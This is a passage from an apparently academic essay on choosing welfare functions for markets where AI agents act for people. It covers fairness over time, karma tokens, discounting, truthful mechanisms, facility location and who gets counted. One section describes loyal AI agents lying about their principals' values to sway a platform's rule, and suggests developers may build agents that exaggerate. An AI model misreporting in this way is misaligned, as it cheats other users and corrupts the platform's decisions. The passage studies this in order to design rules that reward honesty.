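Hall and colleagues show how much depends on the period we consider. In one of their examples, a task comes up twice. One of two users can do it alone at a cost of 10, or they can split it at a cost of 8 each. The platform applies maximin, so it wants to make the largest cost as small as possible. It can assess each round separately or both together, using expected or actual costs:

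| What the platform minimises | Split both times | Take turns | Toss a coin each time | Toss once, then swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest expected cost in each round, added up | 16 | 20 | **10** | **10** |
| Largest actual cost in each round, added up | **16** | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Largest expected total | 16 | **10** | **10** | **10** |
| Largest actual total, on average | 16 | **10** | 15 | **10** |

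A platform that insists on equal results in every round splits the task, which costs each user 16 in total, while taking turns would cost each of them 10. So being fair in every trade can leave everyone worse off than being fair over several trades. A utilitarian doesn't face this choice, because all four methods give the same ranking when we add up costs.

Being fair over time requires a record of the past. Hall and colleagues simulate an operator who divides spare buses between a city and a suburb for a week and applies maximin to the time passengers save. If the operator plans using average demand, the two areas benefit almost equally in a typical week, but very unequally when the city is busy every day. If the operator tracks what each area has gained and compensates for earlier days, the gap at the end of the busy week is much smaller. Someone must decide how far back the record should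 go, since people may not want decisions from ten years ago to affect today's.

Promises of later compensation can also fail. In another simulation, a plan for sharing electricity gives one household nothing from the grid at first and makes up for it later. But controllers of this kind carry out only the first step of a plan before making a new one, so Hall and colleagues warn that the household might never receive any energy. The controller therefore has to keep a record of what the household is owed.

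Karma systems keep this record in tokens. In the version that Elokda and colleagues describe, drivers bid tokens each day for access to a highway's priority lanes. The winners give up tokens, which the system shares among all the drivers at the end of the day. Drivers can't trade the tokens, so they can't buy priority with money. Those who give way today have more tokens to bid when they are in a hurry.

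Suppose Ana and Ben want the same computing slot two weeks in a row. The slot is worth 9 to a user with an urgent job and 1 to a user without one. Ana has an urgent job in the first week and Ben has one in the second. If the platform tosses a coin each week, each user has an expected total of 5. If the platform instead gives the slot to the user with the urgent job each week, each user gets 9.

Without money or tokens, a one-off rule that favours urgent requests gives every agent a reason to claim maximum urgency. Tokens discourage this because using one now means giving up priority later. Elokda and colleagues give an example in which each driver receives one token to cover two days. The priority lanes have room for half the drivers, and each driver has a 50% chance of being in a hurry on either day. If access is worth more than three times as much to a driver in a hurry as to one who isn't,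 a driver does best on the first day by bidding only when in a hurry, whatever the others do.

They also compare welfare functions in a model of 9,000 commuters. Every commuter has the same average urgency, but some have the same mild urgency every day, while others are rarely in a hurry but extremely so when they are. Maximising the Nash product separately for each day gives all of them equal shares of every departure time, because the scale of each person's urgency doesn't affect the result. Maximising the product over the long run leaves commuters better off. Those who are rarely in a hurry give up many ordinary slots for more of the best ones, and the steady commuters get more of the rest. If the operator instead maximises the sum of urgency-weighted benefits, the steady commuters never get into the priority lanes, because enough other people are always in a greater hurry.

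A similar system already distributes donated food in the United States. Food banks in the Feeding America network bid "shares" for donations, and each day the system returns the shares spent to the food banks in proportion to the number of people they serve. Elokda and colleagues report that food banks spend only a small part of their shares each day and save the rest for times when other donations are scarce.

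Karma works best for needs that come and go. When people have equal rights to a single resource, each gets the same share in the long run, even someone whose need is always urgent. The operator can give that person a larger allowance, as Elokda and colleagues suggest for emergency carers, but must then decide whose needs qualify. Elokda and colleagues also think it unreasonable to expect people to bid so often, and propose software that would bid for them.

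### Principals who discount the future differently

When one AI agent acts for several principals over many years, they may disagree about how much the future matters. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study an agent that maximises the sum of its principals' discounted payoffs. In their example, Alice and Bob run a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they expanded it, each would pay $1 million and earn nothing for a year, then earn $6 million a year. For each year of delay, Alice multiplies the value of a payment by 2/3 and Bob by 1/3.

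The table shows what each plan is worth to Alice and Bob at the start, in millions of dollars. The last column shows the Nash product, with a fallback of zero.

| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2 | 13 | 22 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14 | 37.9 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | **14.11** | 41.8 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14 | **42.3** |
| Never | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 40.5 |

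Alice would expand immediately and Bob never would. The sum is highest if the agent waits two years, and the product is highest if it waits three. Maximin favours Bob's plan, because Bob has the lower number in every row.

These numbers contain a hidden comparison between people. An income of $3 million a year for ever is worth 9 to Alice and 4.5 to Bob only because Alice is more patient. A dollar two years away counts four times as much in Alice's total as in Bob's, and a dollar ten years away about a thousand times as much. Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent maximising the sum will eventually follow the most patient principal's preferences and use the others' only to break ties.

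The agent also has to remember when it started. If it recalculates the best plan after two years, it faces the same choice as before and decides to wait another two years, so it never expands, even though the best plan at the start was to expand after two years. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove more generally that when members of a group share a stream of consumption but discount the future differently, any Pareto-efficient way of combining their preferences is time inconsistent unless one person dictates the choice. In their laboratory experiments, three quarters of the people who chose for a group gave extra weight to the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. An agent can avoid the problem by continuing to measure time from the original date, but its principals may later ask why an old plan should bind them.

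Both principals could do better than under any plan in the table if one paid the other. Suppose Alice has $7 million, pays the whole $2 million cost of expanding now, and buys Bob's half of the hotel for $5 million. At their own discount rates, the deal is worth $5 million to Bob and $17 million to Alice, more than each would get from any shared plan. An agent that only looks for the best compromise on when to expand would miss this deal.

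### One week's trades and a whole life

Many egalitarians and prioritarians care about how well people's whole lives go, but our table of schedules covers only one week of computing time. As we saw, adding 100 units to everyone's welfare can switch a prioritarian's choice from B to A. The square-root rule also switches (37.1 for A and 36.7 for B), so its choice depends on how much welfare users already have from the rest of their lives.

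Suppose instead that only Chen is already well off, with 200 units from elsewhere:

| Schedule | Ana | Ben | Chen | Sum | Minimum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 64 | 204 | **368** | **64** | **32.3** |
| B | 64 | 49 | 236 | 349 | 49 | 30.4 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 240 | 320 | 40 | 28.1 |

All three functions now rank A first. A platform that saw only its own trades and chose C to help the user who seemed worst off would take hours from Ana and Ben to help the person who was already best off.

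The sum is less vulnerable to this mistake, because a utilitarian needs to know only how much each person gains. But those gains may depend on the rest of a person's life, since an hour of computing time can matter less to someone who has other machines. The Nash product with a fallback of no hours still ranks B first, because the 200 units raise Chen's fallback and result equally. The product is therefore easy to apply, but it would rank B first even if Chen were the richest person on the platform.

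If the welfare from a trade is tiny compared with a whole life, the square-root rule works almost like a weighted sum that gives more weight to people whose lives are going worse. When everyone's life is going equally well, the weights are equal and the prioritarian agrees with the utilitarian about A. As shown earlier, B overtakes A once Chen's weight is about 1.6 times the others', which happens under the square-root rule when Chen's lifetime welfare is below about 39% of Ana's and Ben's. A prioritarian platform therefore needs a rough idea of how people's lives compare much more than it needs a precise score for the week.

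One argument for judging each resource separately is that some goods are too important to trade away. Elokda and colleagues discuss whether a city should have one karma account for everything or separate accounts for transport and energy. In their model, combining two accounts leaves no user worse off, because everyone can keep their original shares. But they worry that poorer people might accept colder homes in exchange for faster journeys, damaging their health in ways the model ignores.

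A platform with no information about its users' lives shouldn't treat a user's low score on its trades as evidence that the user is badly off. It can still give users equal budgets or let them take turns, because these rules give people a fair share without requiring a judgment about whose life is worse. It can also guarantee everyone a minimum. A minimum is easier to justify for heating or a medical appointment, which almost anyone would suffer without, than for spare time on a fast machine.

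## What agents know and report about their principals

Every welfare function uses numbers about people, and in an agent-mediated market most of those numbers come from AI agents. An agent can report a misleading number because its principal wants something that is bad for the principal, or because misreporting gets the principal a better result.

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites a study by Zhu and colleagues in which more than 200 people negotiated with help from AI. The participants preferred an advisor that left them in control, but they got better outcomes from a delegate that negotiated in their place. Which one gave them more welfare depends on whether we define welfare by their preferences about the agents or by the outcomes of the negotiation.

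### Preferences or interests

An agent could report its principal's stated preferences, or the preferences its principal would have after learning the facts and thinking carefully. It could also report on interests such as health and income, which may affect the principal's welfare even if the principal doesn't care about them.

Harsanyi favoured informed preferences. He accepted that people sometimes want what is bad for them, but only in the sense that they would want something else on reflection. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) quotes his principle that the ultimate test of what is good for someone is "his own wants and his own preferences". An AI agent can often apply this principle by asking. If a traveller wants the room above the bar, the agent can mention the noise and ask again without overruling the traveller.

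Asking principals what they want doesn't solve the problem Sen raised, that lasting poverty shapes people's preferences. Suppose years of poor service have taught Chen to be content with anything, so Chen's agent truthfully reports 50 under all three schedules. Schedule A is then worth (100, 64, 50), B (64, 49, 50) and C (40, 40, 50). A now ranks first under the sum, the sum of square roots, the Nash product and even maximin, although it gives Chen only the leftover hours. Using informed preferences may not change this result, because Chen may already know every relevant fact.

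Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, makes a similar point with Dickens's Tiny Tim, who is disabled but very happy. Egalitarians would give him a wheelchair without first checking whether he was miserable. Cohen takes this from Sen's lecture *Equality of What?* (1979), which argues that a contented disabled person has a claim to help because of what they are unable to do.

But a measure of what people can do also misses pain. Cohen imagines a man who moves his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards. He needs expensive medicine, although he lacks no ability. Cohen therefore wants to count both suffering and lack of ability as disadvantages. Dworkin (1981), in *What is Equality?*, argues that people value enjoyment differently. One scholar may give up far more social pleasure for creative work than another, so making the two equal in enjoyment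 could leave them unequal in what they care about more.

A platform can use preferences and interests for different purposes. Chen's informed preferences should decide which of two equally long slots Chen gets, since the choice affects only Chen. To judge whether Chen is worse off than Ana, the platform should also use the checkable measures mentioned earlier, such as missed deadlines.

### Expensive tastes

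Equalising welfare would give more resources to people with expensive tastes. Rawls, whom Cohen quotes, objected that this treats people as "passive carriers of desires" who have no part in forming their own tastes.

Welfare functions respond to such tastes very differently. Suppose Ana and Chen share 100 hours of computing time and at first benefit equally from the same number of hours, so each gets 50 hours and a welfare of 21.2. Chen then develops a liking for wasteful software, after which any number of hours gives Chen a third of the welfare it did before.

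| Rule | Chen's hours | Chen's welfare | Ana's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 3.2 | 28.5 |
| Nash product | 50 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| Maximin | 90 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Maximin takes hours from Ana to make up for Chen's taste, while the sum gives Chen fewer hours on top of the lower welfare Chen gets from each one. The Nash product leaves Ana's hours unchanged, so the loss falls on Chen, which is closest to Rawls's view. Prioritarian divisions again fall between the sum's and maximin's, depending on γ.

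The product's answer seems fair if Chen chose the software freely, but not if Chen has an unavoidably heavy job. Cohen compares two people who need extra money to reach an ordinary level of welfare. One buys food at Fortnum's, an expensive London store, because they can't be bothered to walk to a street market, and the other needs kidney dialysis. Only the second has a good claim to the money. Cohen would compensate people for disadvantages that don't reflect their choices, but he admits that many cases, such as that of grumpy people, are unclear.

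To apply this distinction, the platform could score Chen as if Chen used efficient software, provided Chen can actually switch. Maximin would then divide the hours equally again.

### Preferences about other people

Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, which are about one's own goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what others should have. Suppose Ana and Ben resent Chen, and each loses a quarter of a unit of welfare for every unit Chen has. Schedules A, B and C are now worth (99, 63, 4), (55, 40, 36) and (30, 30, 40) to Ana, Ben and Chen. A still has the highest sum and B the highest product, but the square-root rule now selects A instead of B, and maximin selects B instead of C. Both changes hurt Chen. Maximin gives Ana and Ben priority because their resentment makes them the worst-off people in schedule C.

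Hatred can also affect the sum. Chang discusses Bernard Williams's example of a prejudiced majority who find even the presence of a small minority disagreeable. Hare replied that no real majority hates intensely enough for the total to favour persecution. Chang answers that milder hatred would be enough if the majority were larger.

Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the calculation. He based utilitarianism on goodwill towards everyone, and argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another. He at first counted friendly preferences, but later agreed with Dworkin that those should be excluded too. If they count, and Ana likes Chen enough to gain three quarters of a unit for every unit he has, schedule B replaces schedule A as the one with the higher total, by 176 to 171. Someone with the same needs as Chen whom nobody liked would get only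 schedule A.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring these preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, quotes the economists Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, who argue that economics claims to respect people's preferences and that many people care about equality. Manski also quotes Fleurbaey, who explains that such preferences are usually ignored because allocations shouldn't depend on how benevolent or malevolent people happen to feel.

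Fleurbaey's reason is convincing for a platform that divides a shared resource. But Chang shows that Dworkin's exclusion can go too far. If we ignored the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, we would have a reason to discourage it. A platform can avoid this by letting people act on such values with their own share. Ana's agent can give some of her hours to Chen if she wants, but the platform shouldn't count her affection when it decides how many hours each gets.

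### Why a loyal agent might lie

A filter for malice works only if agents reveal their principals' motives, and a loyal agent has no reason to. Agents may also misstate the size of a benefit, and the best lie depends on the welfare function. Suppose Ana and Chen share 100 hours, and Ana benefits three times as much as Chen from the same number of hours. Maximizing the sum of their benefits gives Chen 10 hours, which his agent can raise to 50 by claiming that Chen benefits as much as Ana. Under maximin, Ana gets only 10 hours, which her agent can raise to 50 by claiming that she benefits as little as Chen.

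An agent can also change which of the three schedules wins by understating how much its principal would have. Under the square-root rule, B beats A by 21 to 20. If Ana's agent says that B would leave her with 48, when the true figure is 64, A wins. To get A chosen under maximin, the agent has to claim that both B and C would leave her below 4. The platform can't detect these lies from the numbers, because honest differences of scale look the same.

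Current AI agents may be more honest than this suggests. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had agents make choices for people in simulated job and school markets. One rule they tested was deferred acceptance, in which applicants apply to their favourite option, each employer or school provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, and the rest try their next choice. Applicants can't gain by misstating their preferences under this rule, and AI agents reported preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects had in comparable experiments. The same was true under a modified version that is more efficient but sometimes rewards lying. Another rule, under which lying never helps, did not always produce more honesty than the modified one.

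So these agents' honesty doesn't closely follow their incentives, which is good news for now. But under a rule that rewards exaggeration, customers will do better with agents that exaggerate, and developers competing for those customers will have a reason to build them. A platform is safer if its rule gives honest agents the best results.

### Making honesty pay

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment achieves this by charging people for the losses they impose on others. Suppose our table shows how much money each schedule is worth to each user. The platform chooses the schedule with the highest reported total, and each user pays:

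payment = highest total the others could have had without this user − the others' total under the chosen schedule

Schedule A wins with a total of 168. Without Ana, the best schedule for Ben and Chen would be B, with a total of 85. They get only 68 under A, so Ana pays the difference of 17. Ben and Chen pay nothing, because A would still win if either one were absent.

If Chen's agent claims that B is worth 60 instead of 36, B wins by 173 to 168. Chen must pay the 51 that Ana and Ben lose, for a change worth 32 to Chen. Ana can't gain by hiding how much she likes A, either. She ends up with 100 − 17 = 83 if she is honest, but would get only 64 if she let B win. In general, each user ends up with everyone's total minus an amount that their own report can't change, so they want the platform to find the highest total.

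With one item for sale, this becomes a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Trivedi and colleagues report that recent designs for markets of AI agents have mostly used rules of this kind. One drawback they note is that the winner has to trust the platform to report the second price honestly.

Another drawback matters more for fairness: if the platform passed Ana's payment of 17 to Chen, who is worst off, Chen's agent would have a reason to exaggerate. It could claim that B was worth 46, and schedule A would still win, but Ana's payment would rise to 27. The platform therefore has to keep the money or distribute it in a way that doesn't depend on the recipient's own report.

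### What payments cannot achieve

In 1979 the economist Kevin Roberts showed that payments can make honesty the best policy only for a narrow family of rules. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, set out the conditions. There are at least three options, and any person could place any value on any option. Everyone can make or receive payments, and an extra dollar is always worth the same to them. The rule involves no chance, every option wins for some set of reports, and honesty must be best for each person whatever the others report. The rule must then choose the option, a, with the highest value of:

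λ₁v₁(a) + … + λₙvₙ(a) − κ(a)

Here vᵢ(a) is the value of option a to person i, in money. The weights λ are nonnegative, and at least one is positive. κ(a) is a fixed adjustment for each option, such as its running cost. If the rule treats all options alike, the adjustments drop out, leaving a weighted sum of people's values.

Comparing two possible versions of Chen shows why maximin fails. The poorer one values schedules A, B and C at 4, 36 and 40, as in our table. The richer one values them at 104, 136 and 141. If Ana's and Ben's values stay the same, maximin chooses C for the poorer Chen and A for the richer one. Suppose Chen must pay x more when C wins than when A wins. C is worth 36 more than A to the poorer Chen, who will pretend to be richer if x is more than 36. It is worth 37 more to the richer Chen, who will pretend to be poorer if x is less than 37. No payment prevents both lies.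 A similar comparison rules out the square-root rule and the Nash product.

Roberts's theorem depends on what payments can reveal, which weakens any support utilitarians might take from it. A platform can learn from payments how much Chen would pay to change schedules, but not how well off Chen is. When it can compare differences in welfare but not levels, weighted sums of welfare are the only rules left, as we saw earlier. Mishra and Sen prove a version of Roberts's theorem through the same kind of result. But being unable to compare welfare levels is no reason to think they don't matter, just as a hospital that couldn't find out who was in most pain would have no reason to decide that pain doesn't matter.

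The theorem also gives utilitarians less than they need, because the values are in money and the weights could favour anyone. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) drops the assumption that money is always worth the same to a person. If taking part must never make anyone worse off and the platform pays no subsidies, the only truthful rules in its setting still maximise weighted sums of willingness to pay, possibly with a fixed adjustment for each option. So a utilitarian platform can't simply ask people how much a dollar matters to them and adjust their weights.

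For egalitarians and prioritarians, then, the theorem describes a loss that better information can reduce. Suppose the platform has verified records showing that Chen's life is going badly, and it gives Chen a weight of 2 before anyone reports. B now wins with a weighted total of 185, against 172 for A. Chen pays 25.5, half of the 51 that the others lose, and ends up with 10.5 instead of 4. A rebate fixed in advance could return some of that money without affecting anyone's incentives.

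The theorem also rules out less when the platform already knows something about people's values. Mishra and Sen describe a truthful rule outside Roberts's family for two people whose values all lie between 0 and 1. *No truthful mechanism can be better than n approximate* (2017) notes that most interesting problems restrict people's values in some way, and that some auctions of several identical items have truthful rules that outperform every VCG rule.

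### Placing a shared locker

Without payments, even fewer rules make honesty safe. If people may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only dictatorship. But some choices rule out most rankings. Suppose three users will share a delivery locker on a street one kilometre long. They live at 0, 0.2 and 0.8 kilometres, and each wants the locker as close as possible. Their agents report where they live, and each user's welfare is 1 minus their distance from the locker in kilometres.

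| Rule | Location | Total distance | Largest distance | Product of welfare | Can lying help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median user | 0.2 | **0.8** | 0.6 | 0.320 | No |
| Midpoint of the two end users | 0.4 | 1.0 | **0.4** | 0.288 | Yes |
| Highest product | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.57 | **0.321** | Yes |
| Street's centre, or the user nearest to it | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.245 | No |

The median minimises the total distance, and nobody can gain by lying about their address. The user at 0.8 can report any address above 0.2 without moving the locker, and an address below 0.2 would only move it further away. The midpoint minimises the largest distance, but the user at 0.8 can gain by reporting 1, which moves the midpoint from 0.4 to 0.5 and shortens that user's walk from 0.4 to 0.3. The same lie moves the highest-product location closer to that user, from 0.23 to about 0.36.

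To measure how much requiring honesty worsens the outcome, researchers compare a truthful rule with the best possible outcome in the worst case. *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (Walsh, 2025) reviews the known bounds and adds new ones. Placing the facility at the median keeps the largest distance from any agent to the facility within twice the minimum possible, and no truthful rule without randomness can guarantee a lower ratio.

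Randomizing the location lowers the bound to one and a half. The platform puts the locker at each end user's reported address with probability one quarter, and at the midpoint with probability one half. If the user at 0.8 reports 1 instead, the locker is 0.1 closer to them half of the time but 0.2 farther away a quarter of the time, so on average they gain nothing by lying. The drawback is that the locker ends up at one end half of the time.

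For the Nash product, Walsh compares geometric means, which for three users are cube roots of the product. The median offers no guarantee, because with users at 0 and 1 it leaves one of them with zero welfare. The rule in the table's last row puts the locker at 0.5 if there are users on both sides, and otherwise at the user nearest to 0.5. It always reaches at least half of the best possible score. Walsh also proves that every deterministic truthful rule that treats users alike and never misses a Pareto improvement sometimes falls about 6% short of the best score, so the best guarantee lies somewhere between 50% and about 94%. In our example the median scores higher than Walsh's safer rule, so a platform that expects similar cases may prefer the median despite its poor worst case.

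Someone who wants to minimise the Gini index can't get such a guarantee. With users at 0 and 0.5, perfect equality puts the locker at 0.25. The second user can move it to their own location at 0.5 by reporting 1.

The median therefore minimises total distance without any trade-off, but this depends on the street being a line. Agents that choose a daily time for maintenance are choosing a point on a circle, because 23:00 is close to 01:00. *Improved Approximation Ratio for Strategyproof Facility Location on a Cycle* (2025) gives a truthful rule for choosing a point on a circle, with a total distance of at most 7/4 of the minimum.

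The median also gives every user equal weight, even if travel is harder for some than for others. If the user at 0.8 has a disability that makes each kilometre three times as burdensome, a utilitarian would put the locker at 0.8. The platform can do this by counting that user three times when it finds the median, but it needs evidence of the disability, since any agent could claim that its user has one.

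### Buying and selling

When one person sells to another, even the highest surplus can be out of reach. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item. Aldridge gives the conditions, which are that the two values are statistically independent and that their possible ranges overlap, so a sale is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. No trading rule can then do all of the following:

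- complete every worthwhile sale and no others
- make honesty each side's best policy, on average, when the other side is honest
- ensure that neither side expects to lose by taking part
- operate without an outside subsidy.

One traveller would sell a hotel room for anything above 20, and another would pay up to 80 for it. A VCG rule charges the buyer the seller's value, 20, and pays the seller the buyer's value, 80. Both have a reason to report honestly, but the platform loses 60, the whole surplus from the sale. It could cover the loss with fees on other users, but they had no part in the sale.

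The platform could instead fix a price of 50 and let each side accept or refuse. Nobody gains by lying, but a seller who wants 55 and a buyer who would pay 70 miss a worthwhile deal. This problem is much smaller in larger markets. Aldridge describes a rule by the economist Preston McAfee that sometimes cancels the least valuable trade and uses its bids to set prices for the others. The market loses at most that one trade, from which the two sides would have gained little.

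The theorem therefore matters most when two AI agents bargain alone. Better bargaining skills wouldn't remove the limit, and current agents also have weaknesses. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) finds that they often fail to use what they know about the other side's preferences, and that the first concrete values mentioned strongly influence the negotiation. The price may then depend partly on which agent spoke first.

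A single AI intermediary could also serve both sides, as in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*. The seller can tell it the lowest price they would accept without revealing that price to the buyer. But the theorem applies to any procedure the intermediary might follow, as long as each side can mislead it. The intermediary could do better if it were allowed to check what the two sides say, for example by looking at the seller's other offers.

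## Who is counted and who chooses the welfare function

Even an honest AI agent reports only on its own principal. If a deal harms somebody who has no agent, no report includes that loss. In the RealReal case, a researcher who scored only the shoppers with Muse agents would have recorded a gain, because the scoring left out the people who couldn't buy the held items. Before a platform can apply a welfare function, someone has to choose the function and decide whose welfare goes into it.

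### People missing from the list

Suppose Dara lives beside the building that houses our platform's machines. She isn't a user and has no agent. Chen's job makes the cooling fans run loudly, so the more hours Chen receives, the worse Dara sleeps.

| Schedule | Ana | Ben | Chen | Dara | Sum | Minimum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 64 | 4 | 64 | **232** | 4 | **28** |
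| B | 64 | 49 | 36 | 36 | 185 | **36** | 27 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 9 | 129 | 9 | 21.97 |

If the platform counts only its three users, maximin selects C, which leaves Dara at 9. Including Dara changes the maximin choice to B and the square-root choice from B to A. The sum selects A either way, but it can also give the wrong result if small harms to many people are left out. Among the three users, A's total is 19 units higher than B's. If A left each of 20 other neighbours one unit worse off than B did, B would have the higher total. Those 20 losses would affect the maximin choice only if one of them created a new worst-off person.

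Surplus has the same weakness. If one traveller sells a hotel room to another for a surplus of 60, the sale looks like a gain even if the buyer plans a party that the other guests would pay 70 to prevent. Tomašev and colleagues give a less visible example, the carbon footprint of running the AI agents.

Calculating the Nash product requires a fallback for everyone on the list, which is a problem for people a deal can only harm. If Dara's fallback is a week in which the machines are silent, every schedule leaves her below it. A platform that lets nobody fall below their fallback would then have to shut down. It could use a legal noise limit as her fallback instead, but that limit would reflect a judgement about how much noise she should put up with.

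The list of people counted can also be too long. Suppose we add a destitute stranger whose welfare is 2 whatever the platform does. Every schedule then has a minimum welfare of 2, so maximin ranks them all equally. Leximin, the sum and the prioritarian functions can still rank some schedules above others. A platform that uses maximin should therefore count only people whose welfare depends on its decision.

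### Firms and duplicate agents

Many principals are firms, and a firm's profit isn't the welfare of any one person. It goes to owners, who may be rich or may be retired teachers with a pension fund, and the firm's decisions also affect its staff and customers. Suppose a deal earns $10,000 for a firm with 100 equal owners, and we score money by its square root. The deal adds 100 to the total if we treat the firm as one person, but 1,000 if we treat it as 100 people who get $100 each. Maximin can also go wrong, by protecting a struggling shop that belongs to a billionaire. When a researcher can't trace profits to people, reporting them separately is better than counting them as somebody's welfare.

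Counting agents instead of people causes the opposite problem, because one person can run several agents. If Chen has two agents and the platform adds up welfare agent by agent, Chen's welfare counts twice and schedule B beats A by 185 to 172. If Chen has nine, the platform chooses C. Ana needs two agents to change the choice from B to A under the square-root rule and five under the product rule.

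Extra agents don't change which of our schedules maximin chooses, because a copy of Chen is as well off as Chen. But they matter if the platform divides hours between accounts. If Ana and Chen benefit equally from computing time and Ana opens a second account, a platform that equalises welfare across the three accounts will give her two thirds of the hours. Almost any welfare function therefore requires checks that each account belongs to a different human, as equal budgets do.

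A welfare function might also count the AI agents themselves. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito et al., 2026) scores a simulated society partly by how many of its AI agents survive, and describes this as concern for the worst-off. Survival is a reasonable measure of how well the simulation works, but it measures welfare only if the agents have welfare. If they do, someone who starts a thousand agents creates a thousand new stakeholders, and the total could come to depend mostly on them.

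### Nozick's objection

Some people think nobody should choose a welfare function for a market. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known defence of this view. Nozick holds that whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about. People may acquire things that nobody owns, within limits, and may receive things through voluntary exchanges and gifts. If everyone came by their holdings in these ways, the distribution is just, whatever welfare it produces.

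Nozick starts from any distribution we consider just, perhaps an equal one. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. The spectators were entitled to spend their money, and people who stayed at home still have theirs. If the first distribution was just, Nozick asks, how could the second be unjust? A government that wanted to keep the original distribution would have to ban such payments or repeatedly take the money back. AI agents could upset a distribution much faster than people do, because they can make thousands of trades a day.

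This is an argument against forcing a pattern on people, so it applies less to a platform that owns its machines. Nozick would let the owner choose A, B or C, or sell the hours to the highest bidder, but the owner still needs a reason to prefer one option. A researcher who scores a market doesn't force anything on anyone either, though Nozick would deny that a low score justifies interfering.

The argument also assumes that the starting point is just. Real holdings partly reflect conquest, theft and discrimination, and voluntary trade can't make them just. Nozick accepted this and thought past injustices required correction. Where nobody can trace those injustices, he suggested that a rough rule might be to arrange society so that its least well-off group does as well as possible, which is close to Rawls's view. G. A. Cohen objected to the argument's claim that people who stayed at home lose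 nothing. They keep their money, but Chamberlain can now outbid them for a house and has more power over their lives.

Unequal agents also raise doubts about whether the trades are voluntary. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and they expect agents to negotiate increasingly often for better terms. A follower of Nozick can reply that people have always been free to hire a better lawyer. That reply is good if the principal understood and accepted the terms, but much weaker if a less capable agent agreed to terms that its principal would have refused. However, the natural remedy is for agents to ask their principals before making large commitments, and a platform can require this without any welfare function.

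Followers of Rawls also disagree about whether his principles apply to private markets. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some think the principles govern only institutions that can legally coerce people, which excludes private companies. Others apply them to institutions whose effects are profound. On that view, the principles might cover a marketplace where most people have to look for work, but probably not one that sells spare computing time.

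### Designers usually decide

Whoever builds or studies the system usually chooses the welfare function. Manski notes that economists want a function that expresses society's values but usually have to guess at it, and warns that some pick one that supports a policy they already favour. He adds that people may care about how their preferences are combined as well as about the results, and that economists rarely ask them.

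Designers of AI agents are in the same position. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a single assistant that serves several people, each with a priority weight that someone outside the system has set. It must also never satisfy a request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone with more authority. This rule may suit an office, where managers already have such authority, but using it among customers would need a separate justification.

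Kumar and colleagues chose their own weights. Their score is 0.5 times productivity, plus 0.3 times the survival rate, minus 0.2 times the frequency of conflict. They tested four sets of rules in a simulation that eliminates four of the six agents regardless of how they behave, and three of the four sets had the same survival rate as a result. The survival term, which supposedly reflects concern for the worst-off, therefore had no effect on how those three ranked.

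### What people choose

An alternative is to ask the people who will live with the result. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had people play an investment game in groups of four. In each round, one "head" player received 10 coins and the three "tail" players received equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60% and was then shared out according to a rule. The table shows what three standard rules would pay if each tail player had 2 coins and contributed both, while the head player contributed 5 of 10.

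| Rule | Pays in proportion to | Head player | Each tail player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing (equal shares) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Koster and colleagues cite Nozick for the libertarian rule, which gives players back what their own coins earned. Each rule also affects how much players contribute, and so how much there is to share. Under the egalitarian rule, players got back only 0.4 coins for each coin they put in, and contributions fell over time. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the tail players soon contributed more, but the head player didn't.

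The researchers then trained an AI system to design a rule that would win votes. They built simulated players that imitated how people had played and voted, then rewarded the system for winning their votes. New groups of people played under the learned rule and one of the standard rules, then voted on which to use in a final round. The learned rule won 513 of 776 votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 450 of 740 against the libertarian one and 951 of 1,744 against the liberal egalitarian one. But in the most unequal groups, where the tail players had only 2 or 4 coins each, it got 47% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is too close to half to show which rule people preferred.

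The winning rule mostly pays people according to the share of their own coins they contribute, and pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. It is hard to match with any of our welfare functions because the payments depend on people's conduct as well as on how well off they are. Another learned rule, trained on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, paid mainly the tail players when starting amounts were unequal. That rule lost with 43% of the vote because the head player stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. So even a poor majority may reject a rule that favours it too heavily.

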